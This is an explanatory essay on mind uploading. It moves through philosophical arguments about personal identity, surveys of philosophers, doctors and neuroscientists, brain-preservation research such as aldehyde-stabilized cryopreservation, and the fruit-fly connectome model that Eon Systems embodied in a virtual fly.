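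Hauskeller, who distinguishes a self from the content of its mind, agrees with Goldwater that we can copy only information. He argues that being aware of something is a way of processing information, not a further piece of it. He also points out that he still exists when he is unconscious and his body is only breathing. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff has defended the opposite view, that being oneself is a quality every experience shares, so any copy of your experiences would be yours. Hauskeller replies that you would then also be everyone else, so you would live on in other people when you died and there would be no need to upload you.

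### Two people all along

David Lewis answered the problem of two copies in 1976 without giving up the logic of identity. He thought that a person has different parts, or stages, on different days, just as a road has different parts in different towns. Two roads can share a stretch before they divide, and Lewis would say that two people likewise shared Dave's body before the double upload. One of them continues as A and the other as B.

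The derivation then fails at its first step, because "Dave" was never the name of just one person. Neither of the two people dies, and no single thing becomes two. A drawback is that the number of people sitting in a chair today depends on what technicians do next year. Lewis made this easier to accept by suggesting that we normally count people who share a stage as one.

Philosophers of physics face a similar problem, because on one interpretation of quantum mechanics the whole world constantly branches. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) reports that the philosopher David Wallace sees two serious candidates for an account of identity in such cases. One is Lewis's account, often called the worm view because people stretch through time like worms. The other is the stage view, on which a person is a single momentary stage. On the stage view,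 "I will be on Mars" means that a later stage on Mars stands in the right relation to me. So before the double upload, Dave could truthfully say that he would be A and that he would be B, although A is not B.

Both accounts still need a criterion for which relation between stages counts as survival. Olson points out that, on the usual theory of temporal parts, there is an object made up of you until midnight and your laptop from then on, yet nobody thinks you will turn into a laptop at midnight. Lewis relied on psychological links to exclude such cases, but an opponent of uploading could demand physical links too. The theory shows that a person could survive as two uploads without contradiction, but it doesn't show that anyone would survive as even one.

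Michael Cerullo proposed a more direct solution in 2015, called branching identity, which Wiley and Koene endorse. On this view, a mind can split into several descendants, all with an equal claim to be its continuation. BioDave, who never left the room, would then have no better claim than DigiDave. Chalmers worries about what this would mean for their rights, since both would expect to go home to Dave's house. Numerical identity also can't hold between one person and two, so the relation Cerullo describes must be something else, despite its name, and he needs to explain why we should care about it as much as we care about identity.

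### Parfit on what matters in survival

Parfit tried to give that explanation. In his main example, surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a different body. The operation is impossible because surgeons can separate the hemispheres but can't divide the rest of the brain so that both halves work. But people have survived the removal of one hemisphere. If you would survive when one half of your brain was successfully transplanted and the other half died, Parfit asked, how could it be worse for you if both halves lived?

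*Replication Ethics* (2017) quotes Parfit's answer: "The best description is that I shall be neither resulting person." He nevertheless thought that division was about as good as ordinary survival, and that he might even regard it as better. He concluded that what matters is not identity but Relation R, his name for psychological connectedness and continuity, which can hold between one person and two. On this view, Dave has no reason to fear the no-branching clause, which settles only whether we should call A "Dave".

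Parfit believed that there is no fact about who somebody is beyond such connections. This is more reassuring about uploads than about everyday life. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* quotes his remark that "Ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica".

If Parfit is right, the identity claim may be true and still give no one a reason to refuse an upload. The conclusion of the sculpture argument is that a person does not survive by being replicated. Parfit could accept this and still say that replication is about as good as surviving.

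Olson tests Parfit's view with a thought experiment. Kidnappers are going to scan your brain without harming it and run an upload. They will then torture either the upload or the person with your body, and they let you choose which. If uploading preserves everything that matters, a selfish person should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the upload, and he suspects that most people agree.

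The test is powerful, but it doesn't show that psychological continuity is worth nothing without physical continuity, which is what Olson needs. The person with your body has both kinds of continuity with you, so the preference could show only that physical continuity matters as well. The upload will also remember making the choice and expecting someone else to suffer for it. A follower of Parfit could say that our preference is a habit we acquired in a world without copies. Olson admits that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

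He considers another reply, that uploading preserves what matters only when it destroys the brain. He knows of no philosopher who has held this, because it would make the value of your future depend on what happens to somebody else. In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) surveys several accounts of what people are and also doubts that copying mental states could move anyone into a computer, whichever account is true.

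### Does it help to go slowly?

Many people who would refuse a teletransporter would accept an artificial replacement for a few damaged neurons. Chalmers uses this willingness to argue for uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout, as the argument from fading qualia suggests he would. Dave₁ is the person after one month, Dave₂ is the person after two months, and so on.

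1. Each month's replacement leaves the same person, so Dave₁ is Dave, Dave₂ is Dave₁, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀.
2. So Dave₁₀₀, whose brain is entirely silicon, is Dave.
3. If Dave survives gradual replacement, he also survives if technicians replace his whole brain in an instant.
4. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

Chalmers defends the first step the way he argued that experience wouldn't vanish suddenly. If one month's replacement could kill Dave, his death would in the end depend on a single neuron. Neurons die all the time, so any of us might already have died this way without anyone noticing. He supports the third step by imagining that the surgeons speed up the replacement from months to hours to minutes to seconds, and asking why the last increase should be fatal.

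Hauskeller rejects arguments of this form, including Kurzweil's about a man called Jack, who starts with hearing implants and ends as a program. Hauskeller compares Jack to a glass of water at 20 degrees. The water stays liquid if you cool it by one degree, and then by another, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it will never freeze. Similarly, a self might survive many replacements and then disappear at a critical point.

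The comparison shows that a series of small steps can end in a sudden change. Hauskeller thinks it very likely that Jack's last step ends his self, because that step copies his brain into a computer, whereas the earlier ones only changed parts of him. This reason to worry about Jack doesn't apply to Dave, whose hundredth month is no different in kind from his first.

Goldwater accepts that Dave may survive gradual replacement but denies that this has anything to do with uploading. Replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper one at a time does not fax the paper, and Dave₁₀₀ is likewise a man with an artificial brain, not a transmitted file. This is correct if the silicon stays in Dave's head. But Chalmers also describes a version in which each artificial neuron sends its processing by radio to a computer elsewhere. By the end, everything that used to happen in Dave's brain happens outside his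 body, although nobody has sent a complete copy of him at any point.

Wiley and Koene go further than Chalmers by arguing that gradual replacement and scanning stand or fall together. Their target is the common opinion that a person survives the first but dies in the second, even if both work perfectly. The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose both procedures produce the same physical object, an artificial brain identical down to the last atom.
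2. Now imagine a third procedure, instant replacement. A tiny device sits beside every neuron and learns its behaviour. Then somebody flips a master switch, and all the devices take over at once.
3. Scanning a brain and building the replica across the room differs from instant replacement only in distance. Even a device beside a neuron is 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre away, so both procedures involve some distance.
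4. It would be arbitrary to say that a person survives up to some distance and dies beyond it, and bizarre to say that identical brains contain different mixtures of an old person and a new one. So distance doesn't matter.
5. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days already means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day means about a million.
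6. A cut-off or a mixture is no more believable for speed than for distance. So speed doesn't matter either.
7. So a person survives all three procedures or none of them.

Wiley and Koene think the person survives all three, though they say that their argument doesn't prove this.

The argument about distance is convincing, but adding up the distances between all the neurons and their replacements is misleading. The total comes to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres only because there are so many neurons. If 10,000 people each took one step to the left, their steps would add up to several kilometres, though nobody would have walked that far.

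The weaker part of the argument concerns speed. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. If surgeons replaced a brain over one day, the average device would work alongside living neurons for 12 hours. If they replaced it in much less than a thousandth of a second, no device would have time to exchange a signal with a living neuron. So the fast and slow procedures differ physically, not just in duration. Someone who thinks that a person survives only if new parts join a brain that is still working has a reason to accept the slow procedure and reject the instant one. The boundary between them would be vague, like the one between replacing a roof and building a new house, but that doesn't make the distinction arbitrary.

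Wiley and Koene would answer that the two finished brains are identical, so no one could detect a difference in survival. They prefer a theory without such a difference because it is simpler. But the same reasoning would make a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone the original. Olson uses the stone to show that a copy can match an original atom for atom and still have been made yesterday. Whether something is the original depends on its history, which may leave no trace in the object.

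Gradual replacement doesn't completely escape the problem of two copies either. If the surgeons kept every neuron they removed alive and reassembled them all in another body, one man would have Dave's original brain and another would have an artificial brain that had developed from it step by step. Olson thinks such cases are much harder to construct for gradual uploading, but Wiley and Koene are right that they are conceivable. Anyone who relies on gradual replacement therefore still needs one of the theories that deal with branching.

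Chalmers recognizes that his optimistic and pessimistic arguments can't both be sound. He thinks optimists can best answer the pessimistic argument by treating nondestructive uploading as a division, in which Dave survives in Parfit's sense as both BioDave and DigiDave. Pessimists, he thinks, can best answer the optimistic argument by saying that the intermediate stages are what preserve a person. He instinctively leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is fairly confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and certain that it is the safest kind of uploading.

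### How philosophers voted

Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which asked about teletransportation but not uploading. 38% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31% accepted or leaned towards death. The philosophers' answers depended heavily on their theory of personal identity.

| Theory of personal identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
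| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact, such as a soul | 33% | 47% |

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which had 100 questions. One, as worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54% of those who answered it accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27% towards survival.

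This doesn't show that most philosophers accept the identity claim. Someone who thinks that a digital emulation would have no experiences would answer "death" without considering whether it was the same person. A teletransporter raises no such doubt, because it produces a living body, and this may partly explain why the earlier question got a more favourable response. The two main options also fit poorly with Parfit's answer, that it might be death and still be about as good as survival. If the majority is wrong, people could die because of the mistake, as Hayworth (2010) argues in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, a defence of preserving brains for later uploading.

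## Whether a preserved brain still holds a person

Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has led the Brain Preservation Foundation, wants hospitals to preserve the brains of dying patients so that somebody can upload their minds later. His preferred method starts by fixing the brain, which means filling it with a chemical that locks its proteins in place. A fixed brain has almost exactly the shape of a living one but does nothing, so Aristotle would have called it a brain in name only. It is the closest thing anyone has made to a literal sculpture of a mind.

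A fixed brain, though, is the original organ, whereas a sculpture is a copy in another material. The brain may still contain the connections that stored its owner's memories.

### How to turn a brain into glass

Cryonics, the practice of storing dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, dates from the 1960s. Ice crystals would wreck the tissue, so cryonics companies replace the blood with a cryoprotectant, an antifreeze that lets the brain harden into glass instead of ice. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, the cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain and shrinks it to half its original size. The shrinkage packs the neurons' fibres so tightly that they are almost impossible to trace.

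21st Century Medicine, a research company in California, solved this problem in 2015 by fixing the brain first. Its method, called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, works like this:

1. Surgeons connect a pump to the neck arteries of an anaesthetized animal and send glutaraldehyde, a fixative, through its brain. The fixative ties proteins to the scaffolding inside each cell. Almost all decay stops within a few minutes, and the animal dies.
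2. They keep pumping for about an hour. By then the brain could sit at room temperature for days without changing much.
3. They pump in the cryoprotectant. Because the brain is no longer decaying, they can do this at whatever temperature and speed prevent it from shrinking.
4. They cool the brain to −135 °C, and it turns to solid glass.
5. To check the result, they warm the brain up, slice it, stain the slices with heavy metals and look at them under an electron microscope.

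The Brain Preservation Foundation had offered a prize for preserving the connections of a whole brain in a form that could last more than a century. In September 2015, Hayworth and the science writer Michael Shermer watched the company preserve a rabbit's brain. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* shows what Hayworth found after the brain's night in the freezer. He made three-dimensional images of two places in the cortex and one in the striatum, which lies deeper, and took flat pictures of several other regions. The rabbit brain won the first prize in 2016.

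A pig's brain won the second, worth $80,000, in 2018. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how Hayworth watched the brain warm up and found no ice damage. He took away stained slices, four of which were imaged at one more or less random spot each. The synapses looked as good as those in the fixed tissue that researchers normally use to map connections, and the fibres seemed traceable. The main flaws were abnormal clumps of fatty molecules, which didn't interfere with tracing.

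This is good evidence that the method preserves fine structure, but the samples were tiny. The largest images from the four spots together cover less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so they can't show whether someone could follow a fibre from one side of the brain to the other. The claim that a brain would last for centuries is based on what scientists know about glass and hasn't been tested over that length of time.

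The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* describes the preserved pig brain as a "very, very dead brain" that could return only as an upload. The foundation also declined to support offering the procedure to patients, because one success in a laboratory gives little evidence about quality control in a hospital.

One of the method's inventors nevertheless co-founded a company, Nectome, to develop it for people. In 2018 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, paid $10,000 to join its waiting list. Nectome planned to start the procedure on terminally ill patients under anaesthetic, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its contract with the company after the plan caused an outcry. In a draft paper posted in March 2026, before peer review, Nectome's researchers reported that the wiring of whole pig brains could still be traced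 if they began washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. That might suit somebody who chose an assisted death with a team waiting nearby, but it wouldn't help most people, who die without such a team.

Other groups are trying variations. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, by Andrew McKenzie and others, presents a protocol for soaking an already fixed brain in stronger and stronger cryoprotectant before storing it below zero. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a draft paper from January 2026 on rabbit brains that researchers vitrified, or turned to glass, without fixing them first. The brains shrank, and although synapses were still visible, individual fibres were hard to follow. Diluting the cryoprotectant afterwards partly reversed the shrinkage. If this approach can be perfected, the tissue itself might still be revived, which glutaraldehyde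 rules out.

### Killed by bad philosophy

Hayworth's essay begins with a man who has a bulging artery deep in his brain. A surgeon can reach it only by cooling him to 10 °C and stopping his heart for an hour, during which his neurons will not signal to one another. The man has read that the self emerges from the brain's activity, so he concludes that he wouldn't survive the operation and refuses it. The artery bursts and kills him. Years later, when the operation has become a success, his son says that bad philosophy killed his father, and Hayworth expects our grandchildren to say the same about us.

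His argument depends on separating two things that people call the self. The "POVself" (for point of view) is whatever someone is experiencing at the moment. The "MEMself" is the store of memories, skills, habits and ways of perceiving built up over their lifetime.

1. The MEMself is what makes one person different from another.
2. It consists of lasting patterns of connection between neurons.
3. Fixing the brain keeps those patterns in place.
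4. So a fixed brain still contains what was distinctive about its owner.
5. A simulation built from the brain would generate a new POVself, guided by the old MEMself, and would feel from the inside just like the original.
6. So preserving a brain and later uploading it is a way to survive.

Hayworth thinks most people resist the first step because they believe something unmistakably their own is present in every moment of their experience. He argues that this is an illusion. If he had a stroke while hiking alone and lost the ability to understand speech, he might not notice until he got home and his wife spoke to him. Clive Wearing, whose brain damage destroyed his memories of his past life, wrote again and again in his notebook that he had just become conscious for the first time. Yet he seemed perfectly normal while playing the piano. Hayworth compares the illusion to our feeling that we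 see our whole surroundings in sharp detail. We see sharply only in a tiny area, but we can quickly move our eyes to the rest. In the same way, we can quickly call up any of our memories, so we feel as if they were all present at once.

These examples show that a moment of experience contains much less of a person than it seems to, but not that experience is irrelevant to who somebody is. Two people can have exactly similar headaches, but there are still two headaches, and each person has a reason to care about their own. Hayworth argues that because our experiences are alike in kind, they can't be what distinguishes us, which confuses qualitative identity with numerical identity. The case of Wearing is also a problem for him. Wearing lost a large part of his MEMself, but few people would say that he had died, or that he had no reason to fear a painful injection the next day.

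To test our intuitions, Hayworth imagines a machine that makes a perfect copy of a man called John. Before the copying, John says it doesn't matter which of the two a researcher later jabs with a pin. Afterwards, each John dreads being jabbed and is relieved when the other is chosen. Hayworth concludes that natural selection has made us illogical about ourselves. A simpler explanation of their reactions is that only the John who gets jabbed will feel it.

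Near the end of the essay, he concedes that science can't determine which self we should identify with and that how we weigh the two is a matter of personal preference. This is reasonable, but it undermines his title. If someone prefers to identify with the stream of experience in one body and therefore declines to be uploaded, it is hard to see what mistake killed them.

The fourth step could be true even if the sixth is false. The foundation distinguishes death by present medical standards from information-theoretic death, which happens only when the brain has lost so much structure that no technology could ever recover what it stored. By this standard, someone whose brain is well fixed may not be dead. But Hayworth says that without a POVself there would be "surely no one home", so even he doesn't think a fixed brain has a mind. A fixed brain has something more like the instructions for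 a mind. Whether anyone can follow those instructions depends on how complete they are, and the arguments about emulation bear on whether the result would be conscious.

### What a static map leaves out

The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller objects that a static map of the brain omits the molecular state of its synapses and the activity that runs through them. Michael Hendricks, who studies the roundworm *C. elegans*, made a similar objection in MIT Technology Review in 2015. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists had known for 30 years how they connect, yet they still couldn't simulate the worm. According to Hendricks, a map shows that one neuron may influence another but gives almost no information about how.

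Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that biologists lack general knowledge of how each type of neuron and synapse works. He argued that they could get this knowledge from experiments on other worms and then use it to interpret the map of a particular worm. He challenged Hendricks to produce evidence that nobody could ever tell, from a detailed map of one worm's neurons, whether that worm had learned to avoid a smell.

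Hendricks answered in the discussion by citing a study of taste. When a worm learns to avoid a taste, a particular form of insulin receptor moves to a certain set of synapses. He knew of no evidence that the wiring or even the shape of the synapses changes, although as far as he knew, nobody had checked with an electron microscope. One of the inventors of the preservation method then pointed out that the two men meant different things by "connectome". Hendricks meant a diagram of dots joined by lines, whereas Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed images of the tissue.

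The insulin receptor example is a good objection to relying on a diagram, but a weaker one to preserving a brain. Glutaraldehyde holds proteins in place, so the receptor should still be at the synapse it moved to, and researchers have already located many kinds of protein in tissue fixed this way. But in the scanning procedure that Hayworth imagines, a beam burns away the tissue five nanometres at a time as a microscope photographs it, and anything the images don't record is lost. The technicians would therefore have to know in advance which molecules matter.

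Nobody knows yet whether a preserved brain still holds a person. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, conclude that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Many synapses sit on tiny spines that stick out from a neuron's branches. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, report that in some neurons these spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something other than the spines must record where they belong. A map of a brain that was chemically fixed while cold could therefore be missing many synapses, even though the tissue still contained the information needed to restore them.

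The other part of Miller's objection concerns activity. Fixing a brain ends its electrical signals and lets the differences in charge and chemical concentration across its membranes disappear. That would certainly erase whatever the person was thinking at the time, and it would also erase their long-term memories if those depended on activity that never stops. Neuroscientists differ in how much they emphasize activity. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* contrasts molecular neuroscientists, who look for a memory in a set of strengthened synapses, with systems neuroscientists, who think of computations that circuits perform and who study "representational drift", a gradual change in which neurons respond to the same thing. Even if drift slowly moves a memory from one set of neurons to another, a snapshot should still capture it wherever it is that day.

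### Patients whose brains stop and start again

A more fundamental objection is that a mind is something a brain does, so it ends when the brain stops. If so, it doesn't matter how much information a preserved brain contains, because nothing is happening in it.

The operation in Hayworth's story, deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, tests the simplest version of this objection. Surgeons have used it in some form since the late 1950s. They cool the patient until the brain shows no electrical activity, stop the circulation, make the repair, and warm the patient up. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), a survey of doctors, reports that patients routinely recover full neurological function after 30 minutes in this state. They wake up with their old memories, so long-term memory doesn't depend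 on continuous electrical activity.

A person also seems able to survive a period in which their brain isn't thinking or feeling anything. Someone could insist that the patient died and a new person woke up with the same memories, and no experiment could refute this. But it would mean that these surgeons kill every patient they treat. Few people would believe that a relative who had just come home from hospital had been killed there.

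However, the patient's neurons stay alive throughout. The cold slows their chemistry without stopping it, and the same cells start signalling again when they warm up. A fixed brain will never do this. An opponent of uploading can therefore revise the objection to say that a person lasts as long as their brain keeps the power to start again. This fits Aristotle's example of the sleeping geometer, who still knows geometry, and Ackrill's suggestion that only a permanent loss of power should count. On the revised view, the surgical patient survives and the owner of a fixed brain does not, so circulatory arrest is no evidence against it.

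Experiments on mice show that a much deeper pause is possible. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* reports that researchers vitrified mouse brains inside the skull, turning them to a glass-like solid, and kept them at −140 °C for up to eight days. After rewarming, most of the functions they measured were still there. Only one attempt in three produced tissue they could test, and they examined only one type of neuron, which had done best in earlier experiments. Seth's argument that living things, unlike programs, decay if they stop is true at body temperature, but these neurons apparently stopped and resumed.

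Hayworth thinks a mind doesn't have to resume in the same tissue, because he treats a person as more like Goldwater's novel than Goldwater's painting. Cases of circulatory arrest can't test this, because the surgeons always warm up the same brain.

### What neuroscientists and doctors believe

For their 2025 survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed two groups of neuroscientists. Among researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, 33 responded, or 12.1% of those reached. Among people with abstracts at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, 279 responded, or 7.3%. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted brain preservation enthusiasts in particular.

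Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses, rather than of finer molecular details. Fewer (45.6%) agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules, would in theory make it possible to extract at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze; 32.1% disagreed. Asked what else might be necessary, respondents most often named recordings of the brain's changing activity.

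They then asked for probabilities, telling respondents to assume that the preservation itself had succeeded. Their 2026 survey put a similar question to doctors.

| Question | Who answered | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone, in theory, decode at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain? | Neuroscientists | 41% |
| Could someone, in theory, build an emulation of an animal from its preserved brain and general knowledge of its species, with the same memory-related behaviour? | Neuroscientists | 40% |
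| Could they do so if they also had recordings from that animal's own brain cells? | Neuroscientists | 62% |
| Does a preserved brain retain much of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival may one day be possible? | Doctors | 25.5% |

The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so 41% is a misleading summary of opinion. There seem to be two camps, one fairly confident and one very doubtful. The memory researchers gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few memory researchers that the difference could be due to chance. The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that many neuroscientists share part of Miller's worry about activity. It also suggests that recording from a brain before preserving it would be a partial remedy.

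The median respondent gave an even chance that someone would emulate a roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The researchers defined an emulation as a digital brain that copied the original's internal causes so closely that its behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. They did not ask whether it would be conscious or the same individual, so someone who accepted the whole sculpture argument could still have answered 100%.

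In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 334 American doctors, 150 of them in primary care. They described an elderly patient whose brain had been preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and was shown by scans and biopsies to be intact down to the synapses. The doctors' median estimate of the probability that this brain would still hold enough information for revival to be possible, "even in the distant future", was 25.5%. That estimate doesn't cover how often preservation goes this well or whether anyone will actually be revived. Asked more generally whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 27.9% of the doctors found the idea plausible and 47% implausible.

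The researchers compare the 25.5% with the 22% of people given resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital who reach hospital alive, though they admit that the two figures involve different kinds of uncertainty. The comparison makes preservation look better than it should, because the resuscitation figure comes from counting patients, whereas the 25.5% is a guess about whether the first of several necessary steps would succeed.

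The doctors' judgement also deserves less weight than the neuroscientists', since few doctors study how brains store memories. Those who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, but they may have read about it because they already found it promising. As Gizmodo points out, the survey's three authors all work in cryonics, so they had an interest in the results. That doesn't make the results false, and the authors published their questions in full.

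The doctors were more willing to help patients who wanted preservation than to believe it would work. Most (70.7%) would allow a dying patient to take a drug that prevents blood clots, so that the fixative could later reach the whole brain. If a patient had chosen an assisted death, 44.3% thought it should be legal to begin preservation after the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 28.8% thought it should not. As far as the researchers know, this is illegal everywhere. The rule matters because the brain deteriorates once the heart stops. The prize-winning rabbit was still alive when the fixative went in, and Nectome's later work on pigs allowed a delay of only about 14 minutes.

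In written comments, some doctors doubted that revival would restore the same person, however well the brain had kept its structure. One wrote that it is very difficult to restore something we don't understand. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that a computer model of a fruit fly's brain may have made neuroscientists more hopeful. Other researchers built the model from images of preserved slices, and it partly reproduced the way flies feed. But flies feed by instinct, so the model doesn't show that anyone can recover what a particular fly had learned.

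## The fruit fly brain that runs on a computer

The fruit fly model that may have encouraged those neuroscientists copies the wiring of almost an entire adult brain, neuron by neuron. It is probably the closest anyone has come to emulating an animal's brain. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a version of it to a simulated body and showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating.

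### A map of 139,255 neurons

In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) describe how they made the connectome behind the model. Another team had already cut the brain of one female fly into extremely thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Dorkenwald and colleagues lined up the photographs, and software traced each neuron from one slice to the next. Biologists and volunteers then corrected the software's mistakes through an online project called FlyWire, which would have taken one person about 33 years.

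The map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Biologists have sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types. Another program used each synapse's appearance to estimate which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, it releases.

The map is incomplete. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but fewer than half of their receiving ends could be matched to a corrected neuron. The images aren't sharp enough to show gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between neurons. The map also stops at the neck, where 1,303 neurons leave the brain to carry commands to the rest of the body.

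One fly's brain is a reasonable guide to another's. Where the map overlaps with an earlier, partial map of a different fly, the strong connections and the number of neurons of each type largely agree. However, the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need in order to learn smells, vary much more. This variation matters for uploading because anyone looking for this particular fly's memories would probably start in the mushroom body.

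### One equation for every neuron

For *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a model that runs. They treated each neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which works like a leaky bucket that tips over when it is full. Signals from other neurons raise its voltage, the voltage leaks away again, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and starts afresh. The equation is

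dv/dt = (g − (v − V_r)) / T

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and V_r is its resting level, −52 millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly v can change. The term g is the input from other neurons, which fades by almost two thirds every 5 milliseconds. With no input, v drifts back to its resting level. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, and v drops to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Shortly after the neuron fires, g changes in every neuron it connects to, by the amount

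w = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is +1 if the neuron that fired excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues chose the sign from each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter, counting acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory.

Suppose a neuron fires once and has 40 excitatory synapses onto a second neuron, which is at rest. The spike adds 11 millivolts to the second neuron's g, but g fades so fast that v rises by only about 1.7 millivolts. The second neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it fires only if several such signals arrive close together.

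Shiu and colleagues took almost all their numbers from earlier experiments and models. They chose the exception, 0.275 millivolts, so that a strong taste of sugar would make one motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They didn't train the model to behave like a fly. Their equation is much simpler than the one Brinz used to derive his requirements for silicon neurons, and it treats every neuron alike, whatever its size or shape.

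### Testing the model on real flies

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the long mouthpart it drinks through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, MN9 fired too. This response depends on the fly's actual wiring, since MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 with those strengths shuffled at random.

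They then compared the model with living flies. Using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, they switched on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 types also lifted it, which the model had not predicted.

The model therefore predicted 95% of the types correctly. But only 14 of the 106 had any effect, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct.

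The model also made predictions that contradicted what biologists expected. In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding unless the taste of sugar was strong, whereas biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to slightly salty food. Shiu and colleagues tested the prediction in living flies and found the same pattern.

The researchers also tested the model on the circuit that makes a fly brush its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same key neuron in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the key neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Someone looking at the map alone might have expected both groups to activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group, but nobody has yet tested this explanation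 in a fly.

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions, and 91% were consistent with the experiments. The figure was 84% without the predictions about the 106 types of neuron, for which "no movement" was usually a safe guess. This is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number. But the predictions covered only questions such as whether a neuron responds to sugar, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's exact firing rates are probably wrong. The circuits they tested are also unusually well suited to modeling, because biologists had already identified the neurons at both ends.

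Some of the results depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory, which isn't always true in flies. If the model treats glutamate as excitatory, a bitter taste no longer suppresses feeding.

### Giving the model a body

Philip Shiu now works at Eon Systems. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, described "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and gave the brain model's accuracy as 95%. That figure, which Futurism repeated, matches the result of the test on 106 types of neuron. The overall score was 91%.

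The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation differed from earlier projects that had relied on machine learning instead of brain data. The Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi made the stronger claim, in *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi*, that no prewritten code or AI algorithm controlled the fly's movements.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), contradicts this. The system repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and the model calculates which other neurons fire. Separate programs, called controllers, read the activity of a few output neurons and move a simulated body with 87 joints. The movement then changes what the fly senses.

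| Behaviour | What the brain model does | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | One type of output neuron sets the forward speed | Controllers that learned to walk by imitating real flies |
| Turning | Two types of output neuron steer | A rule, chosen by hand, for how sharply to turn |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activates the antennal circuit, which gives the command to groom | The controller that moves the forelegs |
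| Feeding | The taste of sugar activates MN9 | The link between MN9 and the simulated body |
| Seeing | Receives signals from a separate model of the visual system | Almost no effect on behaviour so far; the company calls these signals "decorative" |

Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the brain model only chooses among movements that other programs generate. The company uses a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a real fly's brain.

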